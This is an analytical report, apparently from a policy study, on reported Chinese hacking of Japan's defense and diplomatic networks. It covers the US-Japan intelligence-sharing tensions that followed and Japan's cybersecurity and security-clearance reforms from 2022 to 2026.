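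But silence encouraged the suspicion that the Americans were in Japan's networks too. Neuberger indirectly tried to assure her hosts that they were not, but the doubts remained. Her assurance was weak evidence, because an American official would have given it whether or not it was true. The fresh evidence of how little Japan had fixed may even have deepened the suspicion by giving the Japanese more reason to wonder how the Americans knew, although the results from the Japanese firms offered one innocent explanation.

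Japan in effect received a tearline, a sanitized version of the intelligence, so it could not judge the evidence for itself. That is tolerable for an ordinary report, but Washington wanted Tokyo to overhaul its most secret networks, and perhaps to let foreigners into them, largely on trust.

Neuberger's visit seems to have led to progress. American officials described a deliberately modest approach. "We're not here to wag fingers," one of them told the Post, adding that the Americans had come to share hard-won lessons. Neuberger also had a willing partner in Takeo Akiba, Japan's new national security adviser, who took on an entrenched bureaucracy. The officials in the South China Morning Post also say the two countries found a way forward only after the visit.

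These accounts warrant some caution because they come mostly from American officials describing the success of an American visit. The timing was favorable anyway, since Fumio Kishida, who became prime minister in October 2021, already wanted to continue Abe's campaign to strengthen Japan's defenses. None of the accounts gives a date by which the hackers were gone.

### What Tokyo said

The Japanese government has never confirmed the intrusions. Reporters asked Chief Cabinet Secretary Hirokazu Matsuno, the government's top spokesperson, about the Post's story on August 8, 2023, the day after it appeared. Jiji Press' *Japan's Matsuno denies info leak over reported Chinese hacking* (2023) translates his reply as "We've confirmed no case of confidential information being leaked from the Defense Ministry" because of a cyberattack. Reuters' *Pentagon confident on sharing intelligence with Japan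 despite China hacking report* (2023) quotes him as saying "we haven't confirmed the fact that security information has been leaked". Jiji's version sounds a little more as if the government had searched for leaks. Both translations refer only to leaks, and Matsuno declined to say whether the Post's report was true.

Defense Minister Yasukazu Hamada told reporters that the government "had not confirmed" a leak of classified information held by the ministry, and would not discuss details. He also said there had been "no case of our operations having been affected by a cyberattack", according to Jiji. The second statement could be true even if spying had succeeded, since spies who want to keep their access avoid disrupting the systems they read.

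"Not confirmed" could mean that hackers entered the networks and took nothing, that they took only unclassified files, or that they took secrets without leaving enough evidence to prove it. Investigators need records of which files left the network to confirm a theft, and intruders often delete those records. A ministry that did not notice the hackers for months might be unable to confirm what they took, or it might know and prefer not to say.

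When the cable story broke in February 2024, the government's response was almost the same. In the Sankei report that Fuji quotes, Chief Cabinet Secretary Yoshimasa Hayashi said that the government had "not confirmed the leak of any confidential information" held by the Foreign Ministry. The ministry's communications division told the Yomiuri that it would not comment, for reasons of information security. The Washington Times (2024) nevertheless opened its story by saying that Japan had "revealed" the attack. The same confusion appears in Fuji's English version of the Sankei report, where a government official "announced" the leak. That official was almost certainly an unnamed source, since Hayashi was refusing to confirm the leak.

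Foreign Minister Yoko Kamikawa came a little closer to conceding a problem when she told the Diet's budget committee, after the Yomiuri story, that information security was "an extremely important foundation for promoting information-sharing" with the United States and other countries. Ryall reads this as an acknowledgment that weak cybersecurity threatened those relationships, but the quoted words are more general and do not admit a breach.

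### What Beijing said

China made no immediate comment on the Post's story. Asked on August 10, 2023, about WikiLeaks and the NSA's spying on Japan, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused the United States of spreading disinformation about "so-called 'Chinese hackers'" to get China's neighbors to accept American cyber forces (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on US Cyber Espionage Targeting Japan*, 2023). The spokesperson said accepting them would be "akin to inviting a wolf into their house", because the Americans could infiltrate the host's systems and use them to attack China without the host's knowledge.

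The statement does not specifically deny that the PLA was in Japan's defense networks. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on February 1, 2024* (2024) gives China's general position, which is that it "firmly opposes and cracks down on all forms of cyberattacks". Wang was responding, four days before the cable story, to American accusations about attacks on infrastructure in the United States.

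The warning about wolves is close to what worried Tokyo in 2021, and the NSA's history makes it somewhat credible. But it doesn't help establish whether Chinese hackers were in the networks. It is also a weak explanation of the Post's story, because Japan had turned down the American team two years before the story appeared.

### How strong the evidence is

The best-supported claim is that the United States repeatedly warned Japan at a high level. Both Japanese and American officials spoke to the Post, and officials cited in the South China Morning Post gave a similar account of the warnings, Japan's reluctance and the November 2021 visit. The claims that the intruders were Chinese soldiers and that they had reached Japan's most sensitive systems are somewhat less certain, and almost nothing is known about what they took.

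The dozen sources probably provide weaker evidence than their number suggests. Few of those officials can have examined the networks themselves. Some had heard about the breach in briefings, and most of what they knew about the hackers presumably came from the same NSA finding. If the NSA misjudged how far the hackers had got, they could all have repeated the mistake in good faith. The South China Morning Post's sources may also include some of the same people.

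In 2024, Japanese officials told the Yomiuri and Kyodo that a leak had occurred, and Sankei quoted a leader in the government's cyber division who called it "an unacceptable circumstance". Because their government had good reason to play the matter down, these statements make the cable breach rather more credible than American claims alone would. They add less support for the reported breach of defense networks, which the officials said little about.

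People on both sides also had something to gain from publicity. The Post's story appeared 11 days before a summit of the United States, Japan and South Korea, when Washington wanted Tokyo to do more on cybersecurity. The cable story came out while a Japanese plan for more active cyber defense was stalled, partly over fears that it would violate the constitution's protection of private communications. A motive to leak a story may affect which details officials share and how alarming they make them sound, though it does not make the story false.

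The claims also fitted what many in Washington already believed. Mihoko Matsubara, a cybersecurity strategist at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT who once worked in the defense ministry, visited in January 2023. Several people told Matsubara that poor cybersecurity was the biggest obstacle in the relationship, according to the passage that Fuji quotes. Matsubara countered with a 2021 survey in which Japan had the fewest ransomware attacks of seven countries. That is a fair reply to the idea that Japan is weak in every area of cybersecurity, but ransomware attacks are mostly carried out by criminals seeking money, and a country with few of them can still face extensive espionage.

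No technical report on the 2020 intrusions is public, but Japan has published much more about other attacks. In April 2021, while the defense breach was still unresolved, Tokyo police referred a Chinese Communist Party member to prosecutors for renting servers in Japan under false names. Attackers had used the servers against about 200 organizations, including the space agency. According to the Justice Ministry's review of 2021, a hacking group called Tick was likely involved, with a numbered PLA unit behind it. In January 2025, the National Police Agency linked more than 200 attacks since 2019 to a Chinese group called MirrorFace and described its methods, according to ABC News' *Japan links hacker MirrorFace to dozens of cyberattacks targeting security, tech data*. Its targets included the foreign and defense ministries. These attacks overlap with the 2020 intrusions in time and target,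 but too broadly to establish a connection.

American officials deciding what to send Japan had the NSA's evidence and did not have to rely on newspapers. The visits suggest that they believed that evidence. Even if the hackers copied no secret files, a finding that they could have was enough to raise the estimated chance of a leak.

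## 2021 to 2024: American warnings and what was actually shared

The reported intrusions gave American officials reason to be more reluctant to share secrets with Japan, and some warned that sharing could suffer. Over the same years, the two countries still opened a joint intelligence cell, linked missile-warning data with South Korea, agreed on a large missile sale and began developing an interceptor together. It is hard to tell whether the United States held back, because nobody can directly observe what it would have shared with a more secure Japan.

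### The warnings

The most senior official to warn Japan was Lloyd Austin, Biden's defense secretary. He indicated to Tokyo that "enhanced data-sharing" for advanced military operations could slow down unless Japan secured its networks better, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted by Stars and Stripes (2023). The Post does not quote Austin or date the warning. The US Department of Defense's *Readout of Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III's Engagements* (2023) records that he met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, the defense minister and the national security adviser in Tokyo on June 1, 2023, and he may have given the warning then.

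Austin's reported warning applied to additional sharing, not existing exchanges. Weak networks are a bigger obstacle to sharing live military data than to exchanging written reports. In an advanced joint operation, a Japanese ship might fire at a target that only an American aircraft can detect, which requires a live link between the two countries' computers. An analyst can remove the sources from a written report before sending it, but nobody can edit a stream of radar tracks by hand while missiles are in the air. An intruder on the receiving network could watch everything that arrives.

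In 2022 Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and Barack Obama's former director of national intelligence, told lawmakers and journalists in Tokyo that Japan's weak cyber defenses were the biggest liability in the alliance, according to *Japan's cyber-security weakness a concern in U.S. defense alliance* (2024), a Reuters story in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Jun Osawa of the Nakasone Peace Institute in Tokyo recalled in an article for the Stimson Center that Blair had also described Japan's cyber team as "minor league" to a ruling-party panel. Osawa thought Japan's new plans could lift it to triple-A, the level just below the major leagues.

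Blair had been out of office for more than a decade, so he was not stating American policy, and a "liability" need not involve leaked secrets. In July 2022 the International Security Industry Council (2022), a Japanese industry group, likewise called cybersecurity the alliance's "weakest point". The group argued in its slides that if hackers shut down Japan's power grid or phone networks, China could defeat American and Japanese forces before the fighting started. That is a serious worry, but it is about keeping essential services running, and fixing it would not necessarily protect secrets.

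Ryall reports that an American official told the Yomiuri newspaper that Japan's repairs at five ministries and agencies, made after the breach of its diplomatic cables, were "too little, too late". This is one unnamed person's opinion, and in the reported remark the official did not mention any information that the United States withheld as a result.

Japanese ministers did not dispute the general point. After the Post's story, Chief Cabinet Secretary Hirokazu Matsuno called cybersecurity the foundation for maintaining the alliance, according to Reuters. Foreign Minister Yoko Kamikawa told the Diet in February 2024 that information security underlies information-sharing with the United States and others. She added that improving Japan's ability to deal with cybersecurity was "a very serious matter". Kamikawa accepted that poor security could reduce what others shared with Japan, but did not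 say that it had.

Outside experts also spoke mostly about the future. Ryo Hinata-Yamaguchi of the University of Tokyo told Ryall that partners would be uncomfortable sharing sensitive data if they thought Japan would lose it, and that this would hinder Japan's hopes of joining the Five Eyes. The American officials cited by the South China Morning Post worried that information the United States shares with some allies could be at risk, which suggests that it was still sharing the information.

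### What the cyber rankings measured

Two international assessments of "cyber power" seemed to confirm that Japan was weak, but cyber power overlaps only slightly with the ability to keep a secret. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a British think tank, put Japan in the lowest of three tiers in 2021. Harvard's Belfer Center ranked it ninth in the world in 2020 and sixteenth in 2022.

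IISS's *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021) assessed 15 countries, mostly by qualitative judgment, in seven categories, including security and resilience. Only the United States made the top tier. Japan was in the bottom tier, for countries with strengths in some areas and significant weaknesses in others, alongside countries such as India, Iran and North Korea. According to Arab News, IISS described Japan as "less capable in the security dimensions" than France and Israel, which it considered the most capable partners of the Five Eyes.

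The Harvard index is more numerical. Voo, Hemani and Cassidy (2022), in *National Cyber Power Index 2022*, scored 30 states on how much they wanted to achieve eight objectives through cyber means, and how able they were to do so. The objectives were:

- monitoring domestic groups
- strengthening national cyber defenses
- controlling the information environment
- collecting foreign intelligence
- building up commercial technology
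- destroying or disabling an adversary's infrastructure
- shaping international rules and standards
- amassing wealth, including by stealing cryptocurrency

Only the defense objective directly measures whether a country can protect what an ally gives it, and even that includes teaching the public good security habits. If all eight objectives counted equally, raising a country's defense score from 2 to 10 out of 10 would lift its average by one point. A government that kept every foreign spy out of its networks but had no intention of spreading propaganda or stealing from banks would still rank rather low.

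Japan fell from ninth to sixteenth during the years when the Americans were complaining, but Voo and colleagues say that a lower rank does not mean a country has become less capable. In most cases, they say, new public data had revealed more about other countries. The list of objectives had also changed since 2020, when the Belfer Center scored seven. The index uses only public information, so it could not have tested the security of Japan's classified networks.

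*Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, says Japan lost marks in both assessments for its limited ability to attack. It also says some foreign assessments rely on outdated information or miss Japanese-language sources, partly because Japan explains itself badly abroad.

Keeping secrets requires vetted staff, careful contractors, well-maintained equipment and someone to read the logs, whereas attacking a foreign network requires people who can find its flaws and a government willing to let them exploit those flaws. The United States ranked first in both assessments, yet the Post reported that hackers have stolen American classified material and that the NSA's top-secret hacking tools became public.

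Offensive skill has some defensive value, because an agency that can get into hackers' servers may discover a breach that way. Japan's low marks for offense may therefore indicate a weakness in detection, but they don't measure its vetting, contractors or secrecy laws.

Other indexes gave very different results. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, ranked Japan seventh in its 2020 index of countries' commitment to cybersecurity, while the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian foundation, ranked it 52nd in 2023. None of these numbers would have helped an American official much in deciding what to share with Japan.

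### What the Pentagon was confident about

On August 8, 2023, the day after the Post's story appeared, a reporter asked Pentagon spokeswoman Sabrina Singh whether Austin had given the warning. She would not discuss private conversations. But according to Rev's *Pentagon Holds Press Briefing Amidst Niger Coup Transcript* (2023), she said the Pentagon was "confident" in its relationship and intelligence sharing with Japan, and that she expected the sharing to continue.

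The reporter then asked whether Japan's cybersecurity was strong enough for the United States to share any advanced intelligence that joint operations required. Singh said that Japan should speak for its own capabilities. She said she was confident in the relationship and confident that Japan "will be able to address" any security concerns, but she did not say whether it had already done so.

Singh therefore gave good evidence that the Pentagon intended to keep sharing, but hardly any about the condition of Japan's networks. She also had reason to be reassuring, because a summit of the United States, Japan and South Korea was ten days away. Her refusal to confirm Austin's warning proves little either way, since spokespeople routinely decline to describe private talks.

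An unnamed American defense official was more candid in the Post's investigation, saying that the United States could not hold Japan to "a standard that we ourselves can't possibly meet" and that "at the end of the day, we're going to share information with them." The aim was to do as much as possible to keep adversaries out. Byman similarly recommends that the United States help allies improve and accept some losses on the way.

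Other officials also spoke of improving security alongside cooperation. In the US Air Force's *Allies, Modernization at Heart of U.S.-Japan Efforts in Indo-Pacific*, Ely Ratner, the Pentagon's senior official for Asia, listed "improving information and cyber security" among the ways the alliance was strengthening deterrence. Chris Inglis, the White House's national cyber director, visited Japan in December 2022 and explained what the United States was doing to secure its own systems. He told the Post that both countries had to invest in the basics.

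### What the two countries began to share

The main public projects of this period followed one another quickly.

| Project | Decision | Start or signature |
|---|---|---|
| Joint intelligence cell at Yokota Air Base | 2022 | Began work in November 2022 |
| Real-time missile-warning data with South Korea | Leaders' commitment, November 2022 | Began in December 2023 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Japanese plan, December 2022; American approval, November 2023 | Contract in January 2024 |
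| Glide Phase Interceptor | Leaders' announcement, August 2023 | Development agreement in May 2024 |

These projects involve quite different secrets, so they are not equally good evidence of American trust.

The cell at Yokota, an American base in western Tokyo, is probably the best evidence. American and Japanese analysts there work together on information collected by both countries' aircraft, ships and drones, including video from American MQ-9 drones that began flying from southern Japan that autumn. The Armitage-Nye group had asked Washington for jointly staffed analysis centers in 2000. The cell opened a year after Anne Neuberger's visit to Tokyo, when American officials still considered Japan's defense networks insecure. Working together on an American base may have partly avoided that problem, because analysts can study a video there without anyone sending it across a Japanese network.

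The missile-warning system carries data on North Korean launches, such as where a missile took off and where it will probably land. Before it started, Japan and South Korea mostly exchanged such information through the United States. The main obstacle to direct sharing was political. In 2019 South Korea threatened to leave its military secrets agreement with Japan during a dispute over trade and wartime labor, and it restored the agreement fully only in March 2023. At the Camp David summit in August 2023, the three countries' leaders promised to have the system running by the end of the year, and they met the deadline. The US Department of Defense (2023) said afterwards that the summit's agreements would improve information sharing.

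Missile warnings are also fairly safe to share, because they are extremely valuable for a few minutes and then lose most of their value. A spy who stole old warnings might learn how well the three countries' radars work, which would do some harm, but would not learn an informant's name. Under the sharing rule, even a recipient with mediocre security qualifies, because the benefit of sharing is high and the harm from a leak is moderate.

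The State Department approved the sale of up to 400 Tomahawk missiles to Japan for about $2.35 billion, at a time when Britain was the only foreign country with Tomahawks in service. In October 2023, two months after the Post's story, Austin and his new Japanese counterpart, Minoru Kihara, agreed to start deliveries a year earlier than planned by including an older version of the missile. That decision is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown over security.

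But Tomahawks are of limited use without targeting data. Japan wanted them to strike targets in other countries, and it had few means of its own to find mobile launchers far inland or check whether it had hit them. It would therefore probably need American targeting data, the kind of "enhanced data-sharing" that Austin reportedly said could slow down. The sale shows that the United States was willing to trust Japan with the missile, but not how much targeting data came with it.

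The Glide Phase Interceptor is a missile meant to destroy hypersonic weapons while they glide towards their targets. These weapons travel at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver. Japan took responsibility for the interceptor's rocket motors and other propulsion parts. Joint development exposes more information than a sale does, because engineers on each side must know enough about the other's design to make the parts fit. It also puts secrets in the offices of private contractors. The two countries had already worked this way on the SM-3 Block IIA interceptor, which they began developing together in 2006 and continued to develop after the Aegis leak. The new interceptor was not due until the 2030s, so most of the sensitive exchanges were still to come when the governments signed.

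Cooperation on cybersecurity grew more slowly than the allies' other ties. Rattray and Lee describe a history of positive diplomatic declarations alongside technical coordination between the two countries' computer emergency teams. A Cipher Brief article that mentions Japan's later reforms still found cyber cooperation far behind military, diplomatic and economic ties.

Sharing could grow despite the intrusions because its benefits were growing too. Japan was preparing to strike back at an attacker and was letting the US Marines station a new regiment on islands near Taiwan. It needed to know more as an ally that would fight beside American troops than as one that only hosted them. The Japanese foreign ministry's *Diplomatic Bluebook 2024* (2024) calls the alliance stronger than ever and links this to cooperation under security laws that took effect in 2016, which widened what Japan's forces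 may do alongside American ones.

Under the sharing rule, American officials could believe that Japan's security was worse than they had thought and still sensibly decide to share more, if the benefit of sharing had also risen. In the earlier invented example, sharing a report with a benefit of 10 units made sense if the chance of a leak was below 5%. If Japan's new military role raises the benefit to 30 units and the harm from a leak stays the same, the limit rises to 15%.

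### Japan and AUKUS

Security concerns were most prominent in the debate over AUKUS, the pact that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021. Its first part supplies Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and its second, Pillar II, covers advanced technologies such as underwater drones, quantum devices, artificial intelligence, hypersonic weapons and cyber capabilities. In April 2024 the three countries' defense ministers said they were considering working with Japan on Pillar II projects.

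When asked about such cooperation, the State Department told Reuters that it would consider Japan's "ability to adequately protect sensitive data and information". This is the clearest on-the-record statement from the period that security would affect what Japan could join, although the department did not say in it whether Japan met that standard. Bill Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official, told Reuters that bringing Japan into projects such as AUKUS was "political theater" because its security apparatus was "still in a peacetime mode and immature".

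Jeffrey Hornung, a Japan specialist at the Rand Corporation, said in the same Honolulu Star-Advertiser story that Japan lacked a system comparable to its allies' for companies to handle classified information. Projects such as the fighter jet Japan is developing with Britain and Italy therefore needed burdensome special arrangements. Osawa estimated that a new vetting system could take up to five years to work, partly because Japanese companies were not used to handling information that requires a clearance.

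Hornung's example suggests that a weak system makes sharing slower and more expensive but doesn't necessarily prevent it. Britain and Italy were willing to develop a fighter with Japan, even though a combat aircraft's design is about as sensitive as anything in Pillar II, so Greenwalt's "no chance" was probably too strong.

Japan's participation in AUKUS faced obstacles besides its own security. American export rules hindered cooperation even among the pact's members. The State Department did not exempt most defense trade with Australia and Britain from individual licenses until September 2024, three years after the pact began, although both countries belong to the Five Eyes. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that Japan might take part project by project but was not being considered for full membership. The three members were still trying to make their own arrangements work,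 so they had reason to hesitate about adding a fourth country, even one that protected secrets well.

In September 2024 the AUKUS leaders said they might first work with Japan on helping the countries' maritime drones operate together. This was a modest start, because a country can share the technical standards that let drones exchange signals and still keep the design of its drones secret.

### Was sharing cut, slowed or threatened?

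"The United States held back" could mean that it cut existing sharing, expanded sharing more slowly than it otherwise would have, or threatened to withhold information to make Japan act. The evidence for these differs a good deal.

There is no good public evidence that the United States cut back what it shared with Japan. None of the officials in these accounts describes a type of information that the United States stopped sending after 2020. A dozen people spoke to the Post, and those who wanted to put pressure on Tokyo had good reason to mention a cut if they knew of one. They said only that weak networks could impede "greater" sharing. The joint projects show that cooperation grew overall, but some reports may still have become less detailed without public notice.

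Slower growth in sharing is more likely, at least in some areas. The evidence is best for contractors, because Hornung describes an actual burden on existing projects, whereas Austin and the State Department spoke of what might happen. Growth may plausibly have slowed for live military data too, given Austin's reported warning. In July 2024, though, Austin and Kihara welcomed new agreements on industrial cooperation and further work on command and control, according to the US Department of Defense (2024). CSIS reports that in February 2025 the two countries' leaders said they would use artificial intelligence and secure cloud services to deepen information-sharing. Better security was therefore part of the plan for sharing more, which implies that the existing systems limited what the allies could do.

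Nobody can say how large the delay was, because there is no country as important to Washington as Japan but with better security to compare it with. Australia comes closest, but it has belonged to the Five Eyes for decades. Some delays also started in the United States. *How DOGE could affect U.S.-Japan cyber intelligence sharing*, a paper from the Swedish institute ISDP, argues that the Trump administration's 2025 staff cuts at American cyber agencies could slow high-level sharing with Japan. The cuts could have this effect even if Japan's networks were completely secure.

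The Post's one-sentence account of Austin's message does not make clear whether the United States used sharing as leverage. Austin may simply have been predicting that Japan would receive less data because its networks were unsafe, or the United States may have been holding back data it would otherwise have shared in order to get something in return. In January 2023 the two governments said that Japan's new cyber policies would "provide a foundation for a wider range of US-Japan cooperation", according to the South China Morning Post. This reads more like an incentive than a threat, though the practical message to Tokyo was similar.

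Any threat to withhold information would have been hard to carry out, because the United States had about 56,000 troops in Japan, and much of the data that would help Japan shoot down a missile or find a Chinese ship would also help protect them. The defense official who said that Washington would share "at the end of the day" was probably just describing that situation. American officials could press Japan over its networks and delay particular projects, but they could not withhold very much for very long.

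## 2022 to 2026: securing defense networks, contractors and the people who handle secrets

In December 2022, a year after Anne Neuberger's visit to Tokyo, the Japanese government adopted a national security strategy. Osawa's Stimson Center article quotes its goal of cyber defenses "equal to or surpassing the level of leading Western countries". The accompanying plans called for the military to have about 4,000 cyber specialists and ¥1 trillion of cyber spending by March 2028, targets that outsiders can check. By late 2026 Japan had come close to both. It had made less progress with private companies, and at the end of 2025 no company employee held a clearance under a law meant to include companies.

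### The cyber command and its 4,000 posts

The Self-Defense Forces set up a joint Cyber Defense Command in March 2022, replacing the smaller Cyber Defense Group. According to a Defense Ministry explainer from August 2025, the command's staff guard the backbone network of the ministry and the forces around the clock. The ministry expects the command to disable attackers' servers under Japan's new active cyber defense laws. The army, navy and air force keep their own cyber units.

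A Defense Ministry paper of May 2023 shows how the ministry planned to start growing. Japan's fiscal year begins in April.

| Unit | Cyber posts, fiscal 2022 | Cyber posts, fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint command | 490 | 620 |
| Ground Self-Defense Force | 180 | 230 |
| Maritime Self-Defense Force | 130 | 540 |
| Air Self-Defense Force | 90 | 840 |
| Total | 890 | 2,230 |

Most of the first year's growth came from the navy and air force, and the joint command gained only 130 posts. The air force could not have trained 750 new specialists in a year, so the ministry probably gave cyber roles to many existing computer and communications staff. That is a sensible way to start, but it means that skill grew less than headcount.

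In *Direction of Defense Capability Transformation (2)* (2026), Japan's Ministry of Defense wrote that it had "largely" achieved its quantitative targets for cyber units and would concentrate on quality in its next program. It gave no headcount. If the targets include the 4,000 specialists, Japan had nearly reached that number two years early. However, the figures from 2023 count authorized posts, which can be vacant, and the forces hired only 9,959 of a planned 19,598 people in fiscal 2023, about the worst rate in their history, according to the ministry.

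Asia News Network (2022) reported an overall goal of 20,000 people dealing with cyberattacks, including the 4,000 specialists. The other 16,000 are mostly staff who buy, run or maintain computer systems and receive some cyber training. They matter for secrecy because intruders often get in through badly maintained machines that no specialist was watching.

To attract better people, the ministry's cyber workforce strategy of July 2024 proposed clearer career paths for cyber staff, new ways to measure their skills, more use of reservists, and easier movement between the forces and industry. The 2026 paper again called for outside talent, especially in AI, data and cloud computing, so the ministry evidently still thought it had too few such people.

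### From one-time approval to continuous checks

The 2007 agreement requires accreditation for computer systems, but accreditation only describes a system as it was on the day of the inspection. If a gateway between two networks passes in April and researchers discover a flaw in its software in June, the gateway still has its certificate even though an intruder can use the flaw to get through.

The Defense Ministry has therefore adopted a Risk Management Framework, which has the same name as the one American government agencies follow. In its fiscal 2026 budget, the ministry describes the change as a move from removing risks once to managing them continuously. After a system goes into use, staff keep analyzing its risks and add protection as needed. In the example, someone has to reassess the gateway in June and then repair, restrict or disconnect it.

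The ministry budgeted ¥22.1 billion for this work in fiscal 2026 and sought ¥24.7 billion in its fiscal 2027 request, published in August 2026. The request covers every system from design to retirement, including those inside weapons and other equipment.

Continuous assessment closes holes, but it does not necessarily find an intruder who is already inside. To find such intruders, the ministry requested ¥6 billion for threat hunting, in which specialists assume that someone has broken in and keep searching for traces. This is the network reform most relevant to what reportedly happened in 2020, when the Americans found hackers whom Japan had missed. Japan turned down help from American military threat hunters in 2021, but the ministry's 2026 paper names Ukraine as a model because Ukraine used such help to find and remove hidden threats before the Russian invasion.

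A third measure, called zero trust, would limit what an intruder can reach. On a traditional network, anyone who gets past the outer defenses can often move around freely. Under zero trust, the system checks every request for access, wherever it comes from. Japan was still at an early stage with this measure, and the ministry requested just ¥90 million for fiscal 2027 to write guidelines for applying it to its systems.

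According to the 2026 paper, the ministry also plans to have the army, navy and air force respond to attacks together in real time under the joint command. Until then, if an intruder moves from one service's network to another's, the two services' teams may not see the same alarms.

### How much Japan has spent

Japan planned cyber contracts worth ¥1.0 trillion (then about $7 billion) for fiscal years 2023 to 2027, about 2% of the whole defense program. The Ministry of Defense's *Progress and Budget in Fundamental Reinforcement of Defense Capabilities* (2025) lists ¥236 billion, ¥203 billion, ¥262 billion and ¥231 billion for the first four years. These amounts total ¥932 billion, or 93% of the plan.

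The cyber items priced in the fiscal 2027 request come to another ¥125 billion. If the government approves them, the five-year total will be nearly ¥1.06 trillion, slightly above the plan. The final figure could be higher, because the government was rewriting its defense strategy in 2026 and left many items to be priced later. One unpriced item is a system for collecting threat information in real time, partly to catch attacks that use frontier AI models.

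The totals are the value of contracts signed in each year, and the equipment may arrive years later. They also cover more than protecting secrets. The largest cyber item in fiscal 2026 was ¥67.6 billion for a common cloud for the ministry and the forces, which should make security more uniform but is also meant to speed up command in war. With a common cloud, defenders have fewer systems to watch but a successful intruder can read more, so the effect on the risk of a leak depends a good deal on how well the ministry separates the data inside it.

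### The contractors' computers

Much of the data hackers could steal from a company such as Mitsubishi Heavy Industries is useful but unclassified. A drawing of one bracket may not be secret, but someone with a thousand such drawings can learn a lot about an aircraft.

The United States protects this kind of information with NIST SP 800-171, a standard from its National Institute of Standards and Technology for sensitive but unclassified government data on contractors' own computers. The 2020 edition has 110 requirements. For example, a company must limit each account to the files its user needs, require more than a password for important logins, keep records of activity, and have a tested plan for handling a breach.

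Japan's Defense Ministry published a Defense Industry Cybersecurity Standard in April 2022 and began applying it to contracts in fiscal 2023. It binds companies that handle the ministry's sensitive unclassified information, including subcontractors, and gives them several years to upgrade older systems. The previous rules mostly aimed to keep intruders out. The new standard also requires companies to detect intruders, respond to them and recover, which Japanese organizations had repeatedly failed to do before 2020.

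The standard binds companies through their contracts, but it works only if officials check that they comply. In fiscal 2026 the ministry set aside ¥900 million to look for weaknesses in the security equipment that companies install, explain the rules to companies, and train the officials who audit them. This was about 0.4% of that year's cyber budget, although the companies bear much of the cost of compliance. The ministry was still funding briefings and training three years after the standard took effect, which suggests that many suppliers were still adapting.

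Two other projects reduce how much each company has to manage alone. The ministry requested ¥50.9 billion for fiscal 2027 to improve a secure gateway it uses to exchange information with defense companies. It is also working out how companies could report incidents through the gateway. The government learned about the 2011 Mitsubishi breach from the press, so a quick private channel would be an improvement if companies use it.

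The other project is a highly secure shared environment for designing aircraft and other equipment. It follows international standards and received ¥17.4 billion in fiscal 2026. It might reduce the need for the special arrangements that Hornung found burdensome in joint projects, but it is expensive and does not help small suppliers that work on their own computers.

### The 2024 clearance law

The 2013 secrets law let the government vet contractors' employees only if they handled designated secrets. In May 2024 the Diet passed a second law, on "critical economic security information", which took effect on May 16, 2025.

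Under the new law, an agency can classify information only if it concerns the protection of critical infrastructure or supply chains, is not public, and would risk enough harm to national security if leaked to justify special secrecy. Such information can include defensive plans, weaknesses, innovative technology, and related information from foreign governments. A designation lasts up to five years and can be renewed.

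The law excludes designated secrets and the technical secrets about American equipment that fall under the 1954 law, so it does little directly to protect the live military data that Lloyd Austin reportedly warned about. It mainly adds a lower tier of secrecy. According to Japan's Center for Information on Security Trade Control, which advises companies on export rules, Japan's agreements with other countries treat information protected by the 2013 law as equivalent to those countries' Top Secret and Secret levels, and the new law covers the level below, Confidential.

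| | 2013 law | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Defense, diplomacy, espionage and terrorism | Infrastructure, supply chains and related technology |
| Matching foreign levels | Top Secret and Secret | Confidential |
| Longest sentence for a leak | 10 years | 5 years |
| Validity of a background check | 5 years | 10 years |

Allies cared about this tier because a government that shares a Confidential report wants the recipient to give it comparable protection. Jiji Press' *Japan Clears 18 Officials to Handle Economic Security Info* (2026) describes the law as an effort to align Japan with Western standards. Companies wanted a clearance that foreign governments and customers would recognize. KDDI Research, part of a large Japanese telecommunications group, told the industry in March 2026 that the law was more than a secrecy statute and linked it to companies' participation in international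 security work. The State Department had raised a similar issue over AUKUS Pillar II, where much of the expertise is in the private sector.

### How a person or company gets cleared

An agency first identifies someone who is likely to need the information. It tells the person what investigators will examine and warns that they may question acquaintances, request documents and consult public offices or private organizations. The investigation goes ahead only if the person consents.

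The Cabinet Office then investigates on behalf of all agencies, looking at seven subjects:

- links to espionage or sabotage, including the nationality of close relatives
- criminal and disciplinary records
- past mishandling of information
- drug use
- mental illness
- drinking
- finances

The head of the agency uses the results to decide whether the person might leak. Ministers and several other senior politicians are exempt, as they are under the 2013 law. Someone who already has a clearance under that law can normally use it for the new kind of secret at the same agency for five years.

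For a company, an agency must first decide that the company needs the information, for instance to repair a weakness in a power grid, and certify that it has suitable premises and procedures. The two then sign a contract, and the agency has the relevant employees vetted. In American terms, this combines a facility clearance with personnel clearances.

### Eighteen officials and no companies

By the end of 2025 the government had cleared 18 people under the new law, according to its first annual report to the Diet, published in June 2026. Seventeen were at the Cabinet Office and one was at the transport ministry. Agencies had requested investigations of 217 people, all of them officials, including 68 at the Nuclear Regulation Authority, and nobody had failed. The government had certified no companies and cleared no company employees.

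The figure of 18 understates how much the system was used. Until May 14, 2026, agencies could name officials to handle the information without a clearance, so they had little reason to hurry. The number has presumably risen since then. The government reports once a year, so the figures for 2026 are due in 2027.

Nine agencies had made 20 designations and lifted one. The Defense Ministry had made none, which fits a law that leaves military secrets to older statutes. Several designations still matter to allies. One covers information on quantum technology that foreign governments gave to the Foreign Ministry, and another covers the police's intelligence cooperation with foreign governments. Four more protect designs for the encryption used on the Foreign Ministry's diplomatic cables, which China had reportedly been reading.

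The absence of companies is harder to excuse, because the law was meant to let people use the information as well as to protect it. An outside expert whom the government consulted for the report asked it to examine why companies were absent. They might not know about the system, might not want to pay for secure premises, or might have no use for the agencies' information, and the agencies might have little they want to share. Another expert worried that each agency could set a different standard for certification, which would be costly for a company that works with several. Osawa had estimated that a vetting system could take up to five years to work, and that estimate does not look too pessimistic after the system's first seven months.

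Early checks on the government's own handling of secrets were mostly favorable. In September 2026, Japan's independent public records overseer reported finding 12 designations proper. It demanded one correction, at the Public Security Intelligence Agency, where four documents did not clearly mark which passages were secret. A reader could unintentionally leak a secret by copying an unmarked passage into an ordinary file.

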